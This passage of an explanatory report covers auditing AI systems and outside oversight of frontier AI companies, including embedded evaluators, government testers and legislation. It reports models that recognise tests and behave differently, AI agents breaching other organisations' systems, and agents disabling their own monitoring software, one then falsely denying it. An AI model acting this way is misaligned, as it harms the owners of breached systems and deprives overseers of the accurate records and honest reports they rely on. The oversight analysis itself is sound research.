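Auditors therefore have to check regular random samples of new cases, both flagged and unflagged, instead of a sample of past cases. If investigators establish the facts for 100 randomly chosen flagged cases each month, they would almost certainly detect a fall in precision from 51 to 29 per cent. An agency can set limits in advance and suspend the model if its results fall outside them.

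### Models without a fixed purpose

The National Research Council's criteria began with a program's purpose. A welfare-fraud model has one task and one population, so an auditor can calculate its precision. A general-purpose language model may summarise case files in one office, translate letters in another and write software in a third. No single error rate covers all these uses, and the developer cannot list them all in advance.

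Auditors can divide the problem, because the agency that uses the model can define its own task and test the model on it. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to summarise applicants' files. Auditors could compare 300 randomly chosen summaries with the originals. If none omits an important fact, the true rate of such omissions is probably below 1 per cent. The result would apply to that office, model version and kind of file, and would not support using the model to translate appeal letters.

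The developer or an outside evaluator can test the model's abilities, particularly those that would be dangerous if misused. Evaluators may ask for a version without its usual refusals so they can estimate the worst case. They may also train it further, because developers sometimes suppress an ability without removing it. These tests can show that a model has an ability, but failing to find one may only mean that the evaluators did not try the right approach.

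Neither kind of test covers unforeseen uses, so for these auditors depend on monitoring and reports after release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that no single group sees everything, because the developer's staff have the deepest access but outside researchers and users often encounter behaviour that controlled tests miss. Brundage and colleagues would also audit the company as a whole, including how it decides to release a model and how it uses models internally.

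### Models that recognise a test

Current language models may recognise a test and behave differently, so keeping the test secret from the operators, as the National Research Council wanted, is not enough.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records of conversations and other tasks came from a test (413 records) or real use (333). AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each company's series of closed models the newest did best. These scores measure how well a model can tell tests from real use when asked directly, but they do not show that it thinks about tests unprompted or acts on what it notices.

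The evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models controlling simulated robots in hazardous tasks and examined their written reasoning where it was available. The reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19 per cent of single-step episodes and 6 per cent of longer ones, where it saw the results of its actions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which produced most of these cases, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes when it suspected a test and 39 per cent when it did not.

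If the suspicion caused that whole difference, a model that suspected a test in a fifth of episodes would appear unsafe in 36 per cent of episodes instead of 39, and one that always suspected a test would appear unsafe in 24 per cent. But the difference may have another cause, such as the kind of task, and *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode the model suspected that a refusal was the expected response and carried out the dangerous instruction anyway.

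Other research is also mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's recognition of tests changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

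Part of the disagreement comes from using "evaluation awareness" to mean different things. A model may treat a prompt as a test of its skill or as a test of its caution. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that a single figure for both can hide changes in the one that matters for safety. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind the researchers measured.

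Evaluators respond in several ways:

- They measure recognition and report it beside the result. Li and colleagues recommend this as standard practice.
- They make tests more realistic, often by building them from records of real use. This is difficult. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name despite its precautions.
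- They read the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion. This gives only a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without writing so.
- They look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between tests and real use in all six models it examined. Some evaluators adjust the internal activity to suppress this distinction and see whether behaviour changes, which requires white-box access.
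- They compare test results with what the model does after release.

Good behaviour in a test that the model probably recognised is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Bad behaviour in the same test is usually more informative, although a model might also behave badly because it treats the consequences as unreal. Test recognition is a much smaller problem for the models in most welfare and policing programs. A fraud model that turns 15 inputs into a score, for example, has no information about who is running it.

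### Are officials harder to audit?

Some researchers argue that learned systems are easier to audit than the people they replace. Kroll and colleagues write that human decision-makers' biases can be hard to find, whereas investigators can look inside an algorithm. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that an auditor can easily query an AI system repeatedly.

An auditor can copy a fixed model, run it on 10,000 past claims, change each person's recorded sex and run it again. If 600 decisions change, recorded sex affects 6 per cent of the decisions. Nobody can do this with a caseworker, who remembers the first file and may guess the purpose of the second. To study bias in car sales, the legal scholar Ian Ayres had to send testers, all using the same bargaining strategy, to dealers. The dealers gave women and minorities worse prices than white men, but every result took a separate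 negotiation.

Tests with altered cases can also give false reassurance. Amsterdam's first model did not use nationality, so changing a person's nationality would have left the score the same, yet the model wrongly flagged non-citizens more often. The auditor therefore also has to compare error rates between real groups. A language model's answer may vary from one run to the next, so a single changed answer proves little. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* goes too far when it describes black-box results as guaranteed to be faithful to behaviour in practice, because some models can detect that they are being tested and may respond differently.

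Officials can testify about their decisions, as they did under oath in the Robodebt inquiry. The explanations a model generates for its output are much less reliable, and the people who chose its data and threshold may have left the agency. A faulty model also affects everyone it scores, rather than the single caseload a biased caseworker would affect, although correcting the model corrects all its future decisions at once.

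An agency choosing between a model and its caseworkers can test both on the same files. It could select several hundred past cases that have known answers and were not in the model's training data. It could then mix them into the caseworkers' ordinary work, run the model on them, and compare the caseworkers' errors with the model's for each group.

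## Outside oversight of the companies building the most capable AI models

Private companies build the most capable AI models, and no US law gives an outside body the access to them that GAO has to federal agencies. Until recently, companies mostly let outside evaluators test a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests come too late, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. Safety also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider cannot examine by testing the model.

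Events in 2026 supported this argument. OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Apollo Research, tests of the final model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise.

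### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that six staff from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had started work under this arrangement. They have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

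METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for its autumn assessment, which removes the incentive that distorted factory audits in Gujarat. It is less clear whether Accenture, a consulting firm that will also evaluate Anthropic's models, meets this standard. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, and that nobody has settled how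 to fund independent evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models, so a harsh finding could hurt its sales. The EU's Digital Services Act bars a platform's auditor from selling it certain other services for much the same reason. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited publication rights than it gives METR.

### What METR found and what it had to leave out

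METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause one by automating research and development. It concluded that the report's evidence did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It published both its original review and an updated one that covered Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers could see what the company had first written.

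METR also ran a pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

The autumn assessment at Anthropic looked more deeply at one question, how much the company's use of AI was speeding up the development of its next models. If each model helps to build its successor faster, people have less time to notice problems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

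METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests:

| Method | Current rate of improvement, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
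| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the rate has doubled, Anthropic would have sped up by only about a fifth without AI.

Outsiders can check little of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who trusts METR's honesty can't know whether another expert would have interpreted the evidence the same way.

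For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it described in October. The assessment began two months before that announcement, so it does not show how the narrower terms will work in practice.

The same access let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but readers could not tell how close to twofold the company thought the speed-up was. In its *Review of the "Risks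 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Members of the British Parliament then asked about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give their committee the unredacted report because the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." US agencies that hide details of a data-mining program from the public can be required to disclose them to Congress in a secret annex, but no elected body can read what METR had to leave out.

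Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, doubts that outsiders can yet "verify" or "audit" the companies building the most capable models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If so, secrecy does more harm here than in a financial audit, because accountants can apply agreed rules to confidential books, while AI researchers still need to see one another's evidence to work out what the rules should be.

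### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | It needs OpenAI's confirmation, or separate evidence, before it can publish what employees say |
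| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, including failures that existing tests missed | The first phase covers one training run, within which METR sets the priorities |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game a score | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some findings |

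The new terms give assessors more freedom than OpenAI's earlier contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) printed excerpts from those contracts, which required an evaluator to get written approval before publishing anything. The 2026 assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI cannot require Apollo Research to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal.

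Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has only six weeks, starting in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce takes no payment and that OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce says its access does not compare with an employee's.

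That is the critics' main complaint. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary agreements but concludes they fall short of Altman's promise.

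The limits on conversations and messages matter more for some questions than others. An assessor can measure how often a model deceives its users without reading anyone's messages, but to learn whether staff knew about a failure and ignored it, the assessor needs the kind of evidence the Robodebt inquiry obtained, including internal documents and testimony from people the organisation did not choose.

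*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance. Transluce's six-week pilot is close to the lowest level, while METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI, which take months, are closer to the second-lowest. None of the three could rule out deliberate concealment. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using a common standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which would help readers compare its report with others.

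### Government testers and the laws behind them

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also test models. Both have worked by agreement with the companies, without legal power to demand a model or stop its release. Their testing can lead to quick fixes for specific faults. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Government testers can also draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that a private evaluator may never see. But they too can test only what a company shows them, and *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, an April 2026 issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, criticized the system.

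The European Union has stronger powers. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to let qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Companies could use the second exception often while evaluators are scarce.

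The code is voluntary, but the AI Act applies whether or not a company signs it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, have experts evaluate a model, restrict or recall it, and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. These powers are divided in the United States, where GAO can inspect a program but cannot stop it.

California's law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, disclose the role outside evaluators played in assessing a new model, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from the developers' internal use of their models. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers. New York passed a similar law in December 2025, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office for advanced AI in the Department of Financial Services,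 which also supervises banks. Neither state requires an outside evaluation, so a developer in California can comply by reporting that it did not use one.

### Who learned of the agents' failures, and when

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Publishing them was useful, but the total includes only incidents that OpenAI noticed and chose to disclose, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers most incidents or a small fraction.

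One case affected a government. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance system. Nobody told the Australian government until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." The delay was between two and four months, depending on the exact dates. Existing rules on incidents set much shorter deadlines:

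| Rule | Deadline | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The state |
| EU code of practice, for serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's emergency office |

A shorter deadline would not necessarily have helped Australia. California's definition of a critical incident covers death or injury after a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A breach with minor effects may meet none of these conditions. If it did meet one, the developer would report it to an office in California, and the organisation that ran the portal might not find out. A better rule would start the reporting period when an agent enters someone else's system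 without permission, whatever the damage, and require the developer to warn the system's owner as well as the regulator.

On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), reports that OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

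In these cases, the system under review can switch off its own log. Overseers of surveillance programs rarely faced this problem, even though a person such as an NSA analyst might misuse a database. Linked fingerprints would not show what an agent did while logging was off, so an outside reviewer would also need a record that the agent cannot reach, such as a separate log of network traffic.

An evaluator inside the company could shorten the delay if it can read incident records and warn the people affected before its next report. In September, Amodei promised that the evaluators' tasks would include reporting incidents. In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for failures that the company's tests and monitoring software may have missed. The findings would give the public a first idea of how incomplete OpenAI's own count is.

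Evaluators need to watch their own agents too. In August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its tests found no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party. Outsiders had also attacked METR twice that year. In March they stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and in May they probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. As evaluators get deeper access, attackers could gain more by breaking into them instead of the company.

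### Proposals to make outside oversight compulsory

Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how they would do this:

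- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

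GAO was lenient with Secure Flight on matters where it had no established standard, which suggests a weakness in the first bill. A regulator that can block a model but has no binding standards would have to build a new case for each refusal, probably against a company that knows the model much better.

The MONITOR Act relies on approval before release, which would not cover models that a company is still developing or using internally. It would also have to specify which updates need new approval, which the European Data Protection Supervisor left open in the Europol case. Evaluators inside the company could see models during development and internal use, but the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay is long in this field. If METR's central estimate holds, Anthropic would make as much progress in those 18 months as it would have made in about three years at its earlier pace.

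Amodei supports compulsory oversight but opposes a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. It also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. METR published its review of the mid-July models 113 days after 15 July, so evaluators would have to begin well before the waiting period to influence whether a model is used this way.

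David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture," Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes a regulator that serves the industry it is supposed to control, often by imposing costs that only large companies can bear. The concern has some basis, because Anthropic already has evaluators on its premises and a billion-dollar plan to pay for more, and it would find such rules easier to meet than a smaller rival would. But the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training, which would be a strange request if the company wanted only commercial advantage. The danger of capture is also greater under the present system, in which each company picks its evaluators and negotiates their access. Legislators could reduce that danger by having the regulator choose and pay the evaluators, and by exempting developers whose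 models are far from the frontier.

### How the company arrangements compare with oversight of agencies

The National Research Council's four questions make it possible to set the company arrangements beside three bodies that have overseen government programs.

| | PCLOB | GAO on Secure Flight | FISA court | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Presidential appointees | Congress's auditors | Judges with life tenure | A nonprofit that Anthropic invited | Four organisations that OpenAI selected |
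| When | Mostly while a program runs or afterwards | Before launch, until the program met all ten conditions | Before surveillance starts, with yearly reviews of some programs | During development and use | During training, testing and internal use, depending on the assessor |
| How | Secret records and briefings, by law, but no subpoenas of its own | Agency documents, test results and interviews, by law | Sworn statements from the government, which the judge can question | Internal tools, data and staff, by agreement | Selected models, records and sometimes staff, by agreement |
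| What | Published reports that agencies can ignore | Ratings on which funding was supposed to depend | Orders that can refuse or stop surveillance | Published reports, with redactions, that the company can ignore | Mostly published reports, with redactions, that the company can ignore |

METR and OpenAI's assessors can watch a model during training, whereas PCLOB usually began reviewing a program years after it had started. METR also seems to have seen more of Anthropic's daily work than the FISA court saw of the NSA's, since the judges relied on written descriptions that turned out to be wrong. The president can't dismiss METR's staff, a protection that members of many federal agencies lost with *Trump v. Slaughter*.

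The weakness of this oversight is that it depends on an agreement with the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

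METR's record is evidence against the claim that these ties stop it from criticizing companies. It said publicly that one of Anthropic's reports did not support its own conclusion, and that the company might have crossed its own warning threshold. But METR agreed both times that the risk was low, so Anthropic has not yet had to decide whether to keep giving it access after a finding that called for stopping a profitable model. Even an evaluator that takes no money has a reason to hold back if it expects to lose access for reporting something very damaging.

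Amodei and Anthropic compare their evaluators with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Both sit among the staff, see work in progress and risk growing too friendly with the people they watch. Their legal positions differ, because a bank cannot choose its examiners, send them home or withhold records from them, and the regulator can fine the bank or order it to change. Even these powers are not always enough. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The examiners had seen many of the problems, but their superiors had not forced the bank to fix them in time. If METR found a comparable problem at Anthropic, its only recourse would be publicity.

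Commercial secrecy also differs from state secrecy. A government can declassify a document when disclosure is in the public interest, and judges and legislators with the right clearance can read it while it is still classified. A company has no duty to release its secrets and has some good reasons to keep them, because rivals could copy its methods and criminals could misuse some of the details. Anthropic argues that its redactions keep other developers from speeding up. This is partly a safety argument, but it would justify hiding almost anything about how the company makes progress. A law could let a legislative committee or a government institute read the full reports in confidence, which would address the concern about rivals and still give the public a second opinion.

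Too few people are qualified to do this work. METR assessed four companies early in 2026 and is now working with Anthropic and OpenAI. One small organisation's blind spots could therefore affect the oversight of several companies. METR also helps the British institute and the European AI Office, so governments depend partly on the same experts. If oversight became mandatory tomorrow, regulators would probably have to hire from METR, its few peers or the AI companies themselves.

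Mowshowitz describes how quickly an evaluator can become an acquisition target for the AI industry. He cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became one of the four assessors, and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Bank regulators face a milder form of this problem when banks hire their examiners, so they require senior examiners to wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but a company can waive rules it sets for itself.
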